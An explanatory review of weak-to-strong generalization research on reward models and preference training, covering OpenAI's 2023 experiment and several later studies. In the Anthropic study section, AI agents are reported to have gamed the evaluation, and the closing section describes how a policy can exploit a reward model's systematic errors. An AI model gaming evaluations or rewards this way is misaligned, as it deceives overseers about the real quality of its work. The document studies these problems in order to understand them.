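# Weak-to-strong generalization in reward modeling and preference alignment

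## How weak supervision of a reward model is tested, and what OpenAI found in 2023

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model trained on a less capable model's labels becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. OpenAI researchers introduced the term in December 2023. They wanted a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected to face later. People train today's AI assistants by judging their answers, but once a system can do work that its judges cannot follow, some of those judgements will be wrong in ways nobody notices. A system trained on them might learn what the judges meant, but it might also learn their mistakes.

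The researchers tried the idea on several kinds of task. The one closest to how developers train assistants is comparing two responses to the same prompt, where the label records which response is better.

### How preferences train an assistant

The standard method for preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps, starting with a language model that can already follow requests. First, people compare two responses to a prompt and mark the better one, which yields a preference pair. Second, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, to score preferred responses higher. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, the model that writes the responses, toward responses with high scores. *Training language models to follow instructions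 with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the assistant InstructGPT, using about 40 contractors who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. Each ranking yields several preference pairs.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The third step trains the policy to maximize its average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the policy could produce responses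 unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO replaces the score r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model.

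RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers can be checked. Preferences cover style and subtler qualities that are hard to quantify, and for these RLHF depends entirely on the people comparing the responses. The formula does not distinguish a good response from one that raters mistook for good.

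In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk on the OpenAI experiment, Burns and Izmailov (2024) used code to illustrate how reward modeling depends on human raters. Suppose a model writes a short program and says it multiplies numbers by two. A rater who reads code can confirm this and reward the model, or penalize it if it had said the program multiplied them by four. If the program is so complicated that even expert programmers cannot fully understand it, and the model says it is secure, the rater has no good way to tell whether that is true, but the training procedure still uses the rater's judgment.

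Raters disagree even on everyday requests. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 70% accurate for other contractors.

### The 2023 experiment

Nobody had a superhuman model to test in 2023, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a small model in place of the human judge and a large one in place of the superhuman system. All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, trained only by pretraining on text, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The comparisons came from the proprietary data that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

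The team split the comparisons in half. They trained the small model, called the weak supervisor, to predict the human choices in the first half. It then predicted the choices in the second half, and these predictions are called the weak labels. The large model, called the strong student, learned from the weak labels alone. The team also separately trained the same large model on the real human choices. This version, called the strong ceiling, is used only for comparison, since nobody would have the correct labels in the situation that worries the researchers. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a 2026 paper on preference reward models, still compares a supervisor, a student and a ceiling.

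A weak label is the probability the supervisor assigns to one response being better than the other. If the supervisor scores the first response 1.2 and the second 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the label is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, or a 69% chance that the first response is better. The student best meets its training objective on this pair when its own scores also differ by exactly 0.8, even if the first response is in fact worse. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, plain training of this kind should therefore produce a perfect copy of the supervisor, including its errors.

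So the large model can improve on its supervisor only by copying the supervisor's labels imperfectly. Researchers hope that the model has already learned to tell good answers from bad ones from its pretraining text, and that a limited number of flawed labels is enough to bring out that knowledge. The supervisor would then only need to indicate the task, not be able to do it well.

To measure how far this happens, the team used the performance gap recovered (PGR):

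PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) ÷ (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

If the supervisor picks the better response 60% of the time, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, the PGR is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100%. The experiment treats the human rater's choice as the correct answer and uses a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human supervisor.

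### Results on ChatGPT's preference data

Burns and colleagues found that the student beat its supervisor in almost every setting, even though it was trained to match the supervisor's labels. The size of the gain varied widely by task and was smallest in reward modeling. There, students usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when they were not much larger than their supervisors. On 22 language classification benchmarks, covering tasks such as sentiment and commonsense reasoning, the largest students often recovered more than half. Chess puzzles fell in between, with students recovering almost none of the gap under the smallest supervisors but more than 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size.

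The reward-model accuracies all lie between roughly 60 and 72%, so a recovery of 10% is worth about one percentage point at most. A low ceiling is expected when raters disagree so often, but it does not explain the low recovery. If random errors flip a share q of the human labels in the test set, the distance of each of the three accuracies from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2q, and that factor cancels out of the PGR. The noise only makes a small gain harder to measure.

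The students' copying of errors is better documented. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy at predicting the human choices often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished one pass through the data. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples over repeated passes. The student got worse while still training on each comparison for the first time, because it was starting to fit the pattern in the supervisor's errors. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which also suggests that they inherited mistakes. However, larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, so greater capacity alone does not make a student copy more faithfully.

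A low PGR is a problem when the judge wants the right thing but misjudges the response, which is the case that motivated the experiment. For matters of taste, a low PGR can be good news if the model has adopted the preferences it was trained on rather than replacing them with others that come more naturally to it. The ChatGPT comparisons probably mix the two cases. A small model may pick the wrong response because it missed a factual error or because it does not share the raters' taste in tone, and PGR does not distinguish between these errors.

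### Attempted remedies

One of several ways the team tried to raise the figure was bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which then labels data for an even larger one. This helped on chess, where recovery was high across small gaps between models and fell as the gaps grew. In preliminary experiments on reward modeling, it gave no gain. That makes sense, because recovery there was about as poor across small gaps as across large ones.

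A second method trains the student on a mix of the weak label and the student's own prediction rounded to yes or no, so that a confident student can disagree with its supervisor. On the language benchmarks, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The method brought no comparable gain on preferences, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement post, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), that it "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

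Stopping the training at the best moment raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. The team checked the student against the human choices throughout training and kept the version that scored best. Burns and colleagues rightly call this cheating, since finding the best moment requires the correct labels, and anyone who had those would train on them instead of using a weak supervisor. Picking the highest of many noisy measurements also inflates the result slightly. The 5 points show roughly how much PGR is lost to overfitting, and how much a stopping rule that doesn't use the correct labels might recover.

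The largest gain came from generative finetuning. Before the student saw any weak labels, the team trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the comparison data, both good and bad, without the raters' verdicts. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. Unlike the stopping trick, generative finetuning needs no correct labels, so it counts as a valid method.

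One weakness of the experiment is that some of the responses came from humans or stronger models, so the texts may have leaked information about good answers that the weak supervisor could not have provided. People supervising a superhuman system would have no responses from an even better system. The obvious check is to repeat the experiment with responses from weaker models only, which the team left for later.

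Generative finetuning and ground-truth stopping together raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) to about 30–40%, in the range of the chess and language results. Ground-truth stopping relies on labels that are unavailable in practice, so the figure is best read as an estimate of what might be possible.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that this setup differs from people supervising superhuman models. One difference is that they ran no reinforcement learning and treated the reward model's accuracy as the goal. In real training, the policy searches for responses that score well, and it may find ones whose high scores are wrong. Accuracy on a fixed test set cannot show whether a reward model that picks the better of two existing responses 70% of the time would remain reliable under that search.

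Future models will also have trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the mistakes. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. To see how much this could matter, the team added a sentence with the supervisor's label to every prompt in the language tasks, which made copying trivial. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to under 5% with the self-confidence method. This is an extreme case, but it suggests that some of the success in the main experiments depended on the students being bad at imitating their supervisors.

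The last problem is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers to many of the questions. A student that has seen good answers in pretraining may need only a little supervision to tell them from bad ones, but no such examples exist for superhuman work. The team found one case without this problem, in image recognition. AlexNet, an older classifier, labeled pictures for newer vision models that had never seen category labels in pretraining, and these students still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. It is unclear whether this result carries over to judging an assistant's answers.

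Imitation and pretraining data both probably made the 2023 results look better than they would on the real problem. That lends some support to the team's conclusion that naive RLHF, meaning RLHF with no further technique to make up for weak judges, "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models". The conference version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), softened "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the reward-modeling result rests on one company's data and one family of models, and the reward model was never used to train a policy. Later experiments on preference data also report higher recovery.

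The team could not explain why reward modeling did so much worse than language classification, and listed this among the open questions. In the 2024 version, Burns and colleagues guessed that a base model may not already have a concept of which of two responses a rater would prefer, as it does of whether a film review is positive. If so, weak labels have less existing knowledge to elicit. The gain from generative finetuning fits this idea, since that step familiarizes the student with the material before it is trained on any labels, but it fits the leakage explanation just as well.

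## Reward models trained on weak preference labels: later results and how far they transfer

OpenAI's student models usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap in reward modeling. Two 2026 studies repeated the test on public preference data with openly available models, and both reported much higher figures in some settings. Those figures depend heavily on the training method, the model family and the initial size of the gap.

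### A search by AI agents

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The training comparisons came from two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test comparisons came partly from the same datasets and partly from two reward model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so the score included an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source than the training data.

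Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing out the student's own judgments without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. The best result was a PGR of 23%, not far above the 2023 range. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their code and findings. Their best method reached 97%, and the search cost about $18,000.

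Wen and colleagues set looser rules than OpenAI, accepting any method that brought out the student's ability, whether or not it relied on the student generalizing from flawed labels. Several of the successful methods combine the weak labels with the student's predictions from before any training.

### How the posterior-label method works

One of these methods, which reached a PGR of 78%, treats the weak label as evidence about which response is better. It combines that evidence with the student's initial estimate to produce a corrected label, called a posterior label.

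The method starts by asking the untrained student to choose between response A and response B, using three wordings of the question and both orders of the responses. This gives six readings, each of which is the log-probability of answering "A" minus that of answering "B". The average of the readings is the student's initial estimate, and their spread shows how stable that estimate is.

The next step is to estimate how reliable the supervisor is without any correct labels. The method models two rates: how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. Both rates vary between comparisons, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the student's average reading, the spread of the readings, and whether supervisor and student agree. The method fits the rates to maximize the probability of the observed weak labels.

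Bayes' rule then gives the corrected label. If the supervisor picks A,

P(A is better) = t × π ÷ (t × π + f × (1 − π))

Here π is the student's initial probability that A is better, t is the rate at which the supervisor picks A when A is better, and f is the rate at which it picks A when B is better. Suppose the supervisor picks A and the student starts at π = 0.2, with t = 0.7 and f = 0.4. The updated probability that A is better is 0.14 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.30, so the student trains on a label that favors B by 70% to 30% even though the supervisor picked A. If the student had started at 0.5, the same weak label would have given A a probability of 0.64. When t and f are equal, the weak label carries no information and the updated probability is π.

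The method softens the less certain labels and then trains the student on them. It then uses the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and correct the labels again, for two rounds in all.

The student's predictions therefore affect every stage. This works well if the student is usually right where the supervisor is wrong. But if the student has a consistent bias, the same calculation can turn a correct weak label into a wrong one, and the procedure would not detect the error.

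Some of the agents' methods relied much less on the student's prior predictions. One trained the student on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all the labels at half the learning rate. It reached 68%, but the agents found it through the same search, and its score has the same weakness as the other methods' scores.

### Limits of the Anthropic result

That weakness is that the agents could submit predictions on the test set as often as they liked and received a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made it a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The 97% is the best of many attempts on the same comparisons, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on new ones. The agents also gamed the evaluation in several ways, though Anthropic's news post on the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*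 (2026), reports that the team caught and disqualified such entries.

A better check is to try the methods on tasks that played no part in the search. The team applied two of them to judging math answers and computer code, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on math and 47% on code. The second recovered 75% on math but made code results worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

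The team also tried the posterior-label method on production data, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a set of helpfulness preferences. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The news post calls the method in this trial the agents' "most effective", but the technical post identifies it as the posterior-label method, which scored well below the best method's 97%. The best method therefore remains untested at that scale.

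Wen and colleagues say the trial failed because the base model's initial readings on the production comparisons were too weak to correct the labels. This fits OpenAI's guess that a base model may have no ready-made concept of which response a rater would prefer. However, the team asked only for a one-letter answer without letting the model reason first, so the readings may have understated the model's ability.

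In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a later study on reducing faults such as deception, Chen, Wen and Kirchner hid the test examples from their agents. They found that optimizing against a single benchmark did not produce methods that generalized.

### Plain training on six datasets

Weak labels can also work well without an elaborate method. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, from May 2026, covers six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The researchers used a 1-billion-parameter Llama supervisor and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor, each with an 8-billion-parameter student. They split each dataset between supervisor and student as OpenAI had.

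When they tested these students on new comparisons from the same dataset, the PGRs ranged from about −89% to more than 1,000%. The spread comes largely from dividing by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which was sometimes tiny. Three of the results for plain training show the problem:

| Models and dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Gain (points) | Gap (points) | PGR |
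|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 1.71 | 5.31 | 32% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05% | 71.50% | 71.31% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 173% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97% | 88.79% | 88.05% | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1,025% |

The Llama student gained almost four times as many points as the Qwen student in the second row, yet its PGR is less than a fifth as high. The Qwen student's ceiling is only 0.26 points above its supervisor, which is about 6 of the 2,332 test comparisons and less than the variation between training runs. If the ceiling had been half a point higher, the PGR would have been 59%; if it had been half a point lower, it would have fallen below the supervisor and made the PGR negative. In the last row, the gap is one comparison out of 1,222.

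PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is the performance of another trained model, which can also make mistakes. That model had one round of training on the dataset's own labels, and the strong model may be capable of better performance.

Dividing the total gain across datasets by the total gap gives a steadier figure. The Llama students recovered 84% of the total gap. The Qwen students recovered −16%, meaning they were slightly less accurate than their supervisors overall. Together, the two families recovered 54%. The Qwen supervisors trailed their ceilings by only 1.3 points on average, against 3.1 for Llama, so the Qwen students had little to recover.

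Preference data therefore does not always lead to the low recovery reported in 2023. The Llama result may be partly explained by the choice of student. OpenAI used base models, while the Llama student was an instruction-tuned model, already trained to behave as an assistant. It may have learned much of what raters prefer before it saw any weak labels. That would make the task easier than supervising a system with abilities that nobody has yet taught it to use well.

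### Testing on other preference datasets

The researchers also tested each student on the two other datasets in its category. For example, they tested a student trained only on HelpSteer3 on Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback. They compared its accuracy with that of a strong model trained on the test dataset's own labels. On average, students from plain training scored 6.37 points below the strong model on the other datasets, compared with 1.01 points below on their own.

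This shortfall mixes two problems. Training on one dataset and testing on another would cost accuracy even with correct labels, and weak labels may cost something more. The paper separates the two by adding a strong model trained on the first dataset's own labels. For the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the accuracies were:

- 72.6% for the strong model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels
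- 61.0% for the strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels
- 54.4% for the student trained on weak HelpSteer3 labels

The change of dataset accounts for 11.7 points of the difference, and the weak labels for another 6.6. This was one of the worst cases. Averaged over all 24 tests, the change of dataset accounts for a loss of 5.22 points and the weak labels for 1.15, so about four-fifths of the average shortfall would have remained even if the supervisor's labels had been as good as the dataset's own.

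The students also kept their lead over their supervisors on the unfamiliar datasets, even though absolute accuracy fell. They were 2.4 points more accurate on average, compared with 1.2 points on their own datasets, and they matched or beat the supervisor in 23 of the 24 tests.

Some of that fall may reflect real disagreement about what makes a response good. Preferred responses average 56 tokens (words or parts of words) in Anthropic Helpful and 389 in HelpSteer3. People made the comparisons in Anthropic Helpful, while UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4's evaluations. Because prompts, response styles and labeling rules all changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

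### Representation anchoring

The researchers suspected that training on one dataset pulls the student's internal representations toward features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, penalizes the student for moving too far from where it started. They keep a frozen copy of the original model and minimize

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + λD

Here q is the weak label and p is the probability the student gives to the same response. The first two terms are the ordinary loss for training on weak labels. D measures how far the student's representations have drifted from those of the frozen copy. It is the squared difference between their last-layer activations, averaged over each response and then added across the two responses. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

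Anchoring reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and the part due to weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23. On their own datasets, the students slightly exceeded the ceiling. In the HelpSteer3 example, accuracy on Anthropic Helpful rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training took about 14% longer. In a small practical test, anchored Llama reward models picked the best of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts 49.9% of the time on average, compared with 47.6% for models trained without anchoring.

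The method did not help everywhere. On Anthropic Helpful, the anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor, whereas plain training had roughly matched the supervisor. The best value of λ was the smallest of the three tested, so a lighter penalty might work better. Anchoring might also have improved the strong models trained on correct labels, which had no anchor. In that case, the remaining gap between training on weak and correct labels is larger than 0.23 points.

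### What theory proves

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied mathematically how a reward model could learn from a weak supervisor without losing what it already knows. They represent a prompt and response as a list of d numbers, x, and write the true reward as a sum of K parts:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each part depends on x only through one direction, θ, which could stand for a quality such as politeness. Pretraining has narrowed each direction to a smaller space of s dimensions for the strong model but has not identified the direction itself. The supervisor has nearly the right direction for one part and no information about the others.

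Awano and Suzuki prove that the student can find this direction from roughly s^1.5 examples labeled by the supervisor, however large d is. For the values in their simulation (d = 1,024 and s = 128), their formulas give about 1,450 examples for the student and 134 million for their method of training the supervisor, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The student's other directions stay nearly intact if the network has enough neurons for them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels overwrites directions that resemble the target.

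In the proof, the weakly supervised student's advantage comes from two differences in training, not from weak labels being better than correct ones. The student trains on examples drawn almost entirely from the small relevant space, and it applies a mathematical transformation to the supervisor's labels. Ordinary fine-tuning uses examples spread over all d dimensions and no transformation. Awano and Suzuki suggest that generative fine-tuning, which gave OpenAI its largest gain on preferences, may have helped in a similar way by concentrating the student on relevant material.

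The theorem also defines success differently from PGR. It guarantees that the student learns the target direction only as accurately as the supervisor's error allows. The student surpasses the supervisor by learning the target while keeping abilities the supervisor never had, and the proof does not show that the student judges the target quality more accurately. The proof covers only the first layer of a two-layer network, so it does not establish how accurate the final scores are.

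### Supervisors working on unfamiliar data

In the preference-data experiments described so far, the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had trained on. People supervising a more capable system may have to judge work unlike anything they know. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness and having them label comparisons about harmlessness.

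Their method, RAVEN, uses three supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. The student first trains with equal weights, only on examples where all three supervisors agree. Training then alternates between fitting the student to the weighted labels and shifting weight toward the supervisors whose labels best match the student's predictions. The team examined the weights in image classification and found that the most accurate supervisor usually received the largest weight, although the method had no correct labels to identify it.

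In the preference test, Jeon and colleagues trained a student policy with a variant of DPO. They scored it by how often GPT-4o preferred its responses to those of the same model before this training, so the results are not directly comparable with reward-model accuracy. PGR was 22% with one supervisor, 41% with a plain average of three, and 59% with RAVEN. In a second test, the supervisors were trained on summaries and the student learned to write in a more human-like way. RAVEN raised PGR from 41% to 50% in that test.

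Unfamiliar data did less harm than might be expected. A single supervisor trained on harmlessness comparisons gave a PGR of 23%, almost the same as one trained on helpfulness, though the student in the unfamiliar setting had three times as many training examples. The three supervisors differed only in their random starting points. RAVEN can favor one supervisor over another, but it cannot correct a mistake that all three share.

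## Training the assistant itself on weak preferences

Most weak-to-strong experiments on preferences end with a reward model, whose accuracy is easy to measure because each test comparison has a correct answer. But an assistant writes new responses that nobody has labeled, so researchers usually have another model grade them. They usually compare two copies of the same policy, one trained on weak labels and the other on human labels.

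### A small model in place of human raters

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, made this comparison on about 100,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on the human labels for part of the data and used it to label the rest. They then used DPO to train policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on those weak labels. A separate "gold" reward model graded the policies' responses to test prompts.

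The 1.3-billion-parameter policy's average gold reward rose from about 2.2 before any fine-tuning to 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels. Over five further random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 with weak labels and 4.67 with human labels. This difference is smaller than the spread between runs, which suggests that the two kinds of labels worked about equally well. GPT-4 also compared the two policies' responses to 100 prompts and chose each policy about half the time.

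A tie is still surprising, since the weak labels matched the human choice on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li found that the result depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When they flipped human labels at random until the same share was wrong, the gold reward fell to 3.91. The weak labels differed from the human labels mostly on pairs of similar quality. On those pairs, the gold reward model scored the weak supervisor's choice only 0.36 points lower on average than the human choice, and scored it higher 44.3% of the time. Where the weak and human labels agreed, the preferred response scored 2.27 points higher than the other.

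Tao and Li's result is compatible with the low recovery that Burns and colleagues reported for reward models, although Tao and Li present it as a challenge to that finding. A mistake on a near-tie lowers accuracy as much as a mistake on an obvious pair, but it probably does much less harm to what the policy learns to write.

The experiment is also a poor test of weak supervision because the task apparently depends more on learning these raters' habits than on abilities that a small model lacks. Labels from an 8-billion-parameter supervisor, 64 times the size of OPT-125M, led to about the same gold reward as OPT-125M's labels. GPT-4, which labeled the pairs from a prompt without training on the dataset, did worse than OPT-125M.

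### Weighting labels by confidence

A weak supervisor's scores also show how sure it is. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, use this by multiplying each pair's training loss by a weight:

C = 2 × (σ(d) − 0.5)

Here d is the supervisor's score for the response it prefers minus its score for the other, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, then d = 0.8, σ(d) ≈ 0.69 and the weight C ≈ 0.38. The weight is about 0.05 when d = 0.1 and about 0.91 when d = 3, so the policy learns about 18 times as much from a pair with d = 3 as from one with d = 0.1, other things being equal.

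The supervisors were OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained as ordinary reward models on 30% of the human-labeled pairs. They labeled the other 70%, and a larger policy trained on those labels with weighted DPO. The table compares this policy with one trained by ordinary DPO on human labels for the whole dataset. Each figure is the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the policy's response higher than that of the model before preference training.

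| Dataset | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, weighted weak labels | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| HH-RLHF, combined | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

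The weak labels led to the higher score in seven of the eight cases. In a separate test on the combined data, labels from a supervisor trained on only 20% of the human labels also led to the higher score, 70.3% to 69.7%.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the scores seem to vary a good deal. For what appears to be the same baseline, OPT-1.3B trained on human labels from the combined data, Afzali and colleagues report 71.5% in one comparison and 64.4% in another. That 7.1-point difference is larger than seven of the eight changes in the table, and the 0.6-point lead with 20% of the labels is too small to mean much.

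The advantage also tended to be smaller for larger students. On the combined data, weighted weak labels beat human labels by 9.9 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student and by 1.8 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Afzali and colleagues note that larger models start from a better baseline, which leaves less room to improve.

### Why weak labels can score higher than human ones

A small model trained on noisy human labels can produce better labels than the ones it learned from, because training on thousands of them can teach it what the raters have in common without reproducing every mistake. Weighting then gives less influence to the pairs on which the raters' choices are hardest to predict. Consistent with this, OPT-1.3B scored 70.0% on average when trained only on the 30% of weak labels with the highest confidence, compared with 66.7% when trained on all of them.

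A fairer comparison would give the human labels the same weights. If the scores of policies trained on human labels then rose as much, the benefit would come from selecting clearer pairs, whoever labeled them. Policies trained on human labels did no better on average with rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for randomly flipped labels, so this partial check doesn't support the noise explanation. But rDPO treats every label as equally likely to be wrong, whereas raters probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

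The grading could also favor the weak labels. In one of Tao and Li's examples, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human rater preferred a response that asked what the user meant, while the weak supervisor preferred one that suggested kale and broccoli. The gold reward model scored the kale and broccoli response 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25. Many people would agree with that ranking, but a policy could score higher on this measure by no longer asking clarifying questions, whether or not the raters wanted that.

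When Afzali and colleagues reran Tao and Li's original labeling method on the combined data, the weak supervisors' labels matched the human choices only about 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. Yet the largest policies trained on these labels scored 56.7% for OPT and 81.4% for Qwen, compared with 56.9% and 78.8% for policies trained on human labels. If policies trained on near-random labels score about as well as those trained on human labels, the score is a poor guide to how well a policy has learned human preferences.

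The policies also have different starting points, because before preference training each one learns to imitate the responses that its own set of labels prefers. If each policy is scored against its own starting point, one that started out worse could score higher without writing better responses.

These experiments are therefore better evidence about the cost of labeling than about supervision beyond human ability, because people can judge the responses in both datasets. The small supervisor was also not much weaker than a larger one, since going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised agreement with human choices only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Confidence weighting would be less reassuring on harder tasks, where a supervisor may be confidently wrong, although researchers have also tested high-confidence labels as a remedy for deception by the student.

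### Transferring the change that alignment made

A small model can also supervise a larger one without labeling any pairs, through the change that alignment made in it. If β is the strength of RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy is

π_aligned(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, r is the reward, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

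r(x, y) = β log(π_aligned(y|x) ÷ π_start(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. The rest is called the implicit reward. With β = 0.1, a response that alignment made ten times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.23, and a response that became half as likely has −0.07. Two versions of a small model, from before and after alignment, can therefore serve together as a reward model.

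Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, train the strong model to make a similar change. For each response in the training data, they minimize

(1 ÷ |y|) × [γ log(strong after ÷ strong before) − log(weak after ÷ weak before)]²

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens and each ratio compares its probability after and before alignment. The loss reaches zero when the strong model's log-ratio equals the weak model's divided by γ. With γ = 1 the strong model copies the shift, and with γ = 0.1, the value used in their dialogue test, it aims for a shift ten times as large.

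They first aligned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model using DPO, which raised its score on Arena-Hard from 2.4% to 4.0%. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to difficult requests against those of a reference model. Transferring the change to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model raised its score from 39.7% to 49.6%, while training the larger model directly with DPO on the same dataset gave a score of 39.3%. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark that corrects for judges' preference for long answers, the transfer raised the larger model's score from 30.7% to 47.0%.

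Zhu and colleagues could not explain why the strong model gained so much more than the weak one. The setting of γ is probably part of the reason, since they found that values below 1 worked best, and these enlarge the shift by design.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the implicit reward to produce better training text. The small model writes responses token by token, choosing among plausible tokens by the score

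(1 − α) log(after ÷ before) + α log(after)

where "before" and "after" are the token's probabilities in the two copies of the small model. A lower α gives more weight to what alignment changed, and values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best. The strong model first learns to imitate these responses. It then trains with DPO on pairs in which the small model's response always counts as better than the strong model's own.

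This method raised the average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 35.2 to 52.7 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 26.5 to 41.6 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Tao and Li's method reached 43.5 and 32.6. Zhu and colleagues' method lowered the scores to 25.6 and 18.1, in sharp contrast to their own results on related models. The developers of a competing method ran this later comparison and may not have found the best settings for Zhu and colleagues' method, so it is unclear how dependable the transfer is.

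The supervisor in these tests was weak mainly in parameter count. After ordinary DPO, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 37.8, already above the 35.2 of the larger model it was meant to supervise. Gains were smaller when the two models were further apart in size. Both transfer methods start with an already aligned small model, and neither tests whether that model's judgment is good enough on cases harder than those it trained on.

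### Optimizing against a learned reward

A reward model's errors matter more in reinforcement learning than in these methods, because the search for high scores also favors responses that the reward model overrates. For example, a response's score might be its true quality plus an unrelated error, with both following normal distributions with the same spread. This reward model would pick the better of two random responses 75% of the time, slightly more often than any in OpenAI's 2023 experiment. But a response that scores 4 points above average would, on average, be only 2 points better in quality, with the other 2 points coming from error. This error grows as the policy reaches higher scores.

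Quality still improves in that example because the errors are random. But errors learned from a weak supervisor often follow a pattern, which the policy can also learn. If the supervisor tends to mistake a confident tone for a correct answer, the policy can keep raising its score by sounding more confident.

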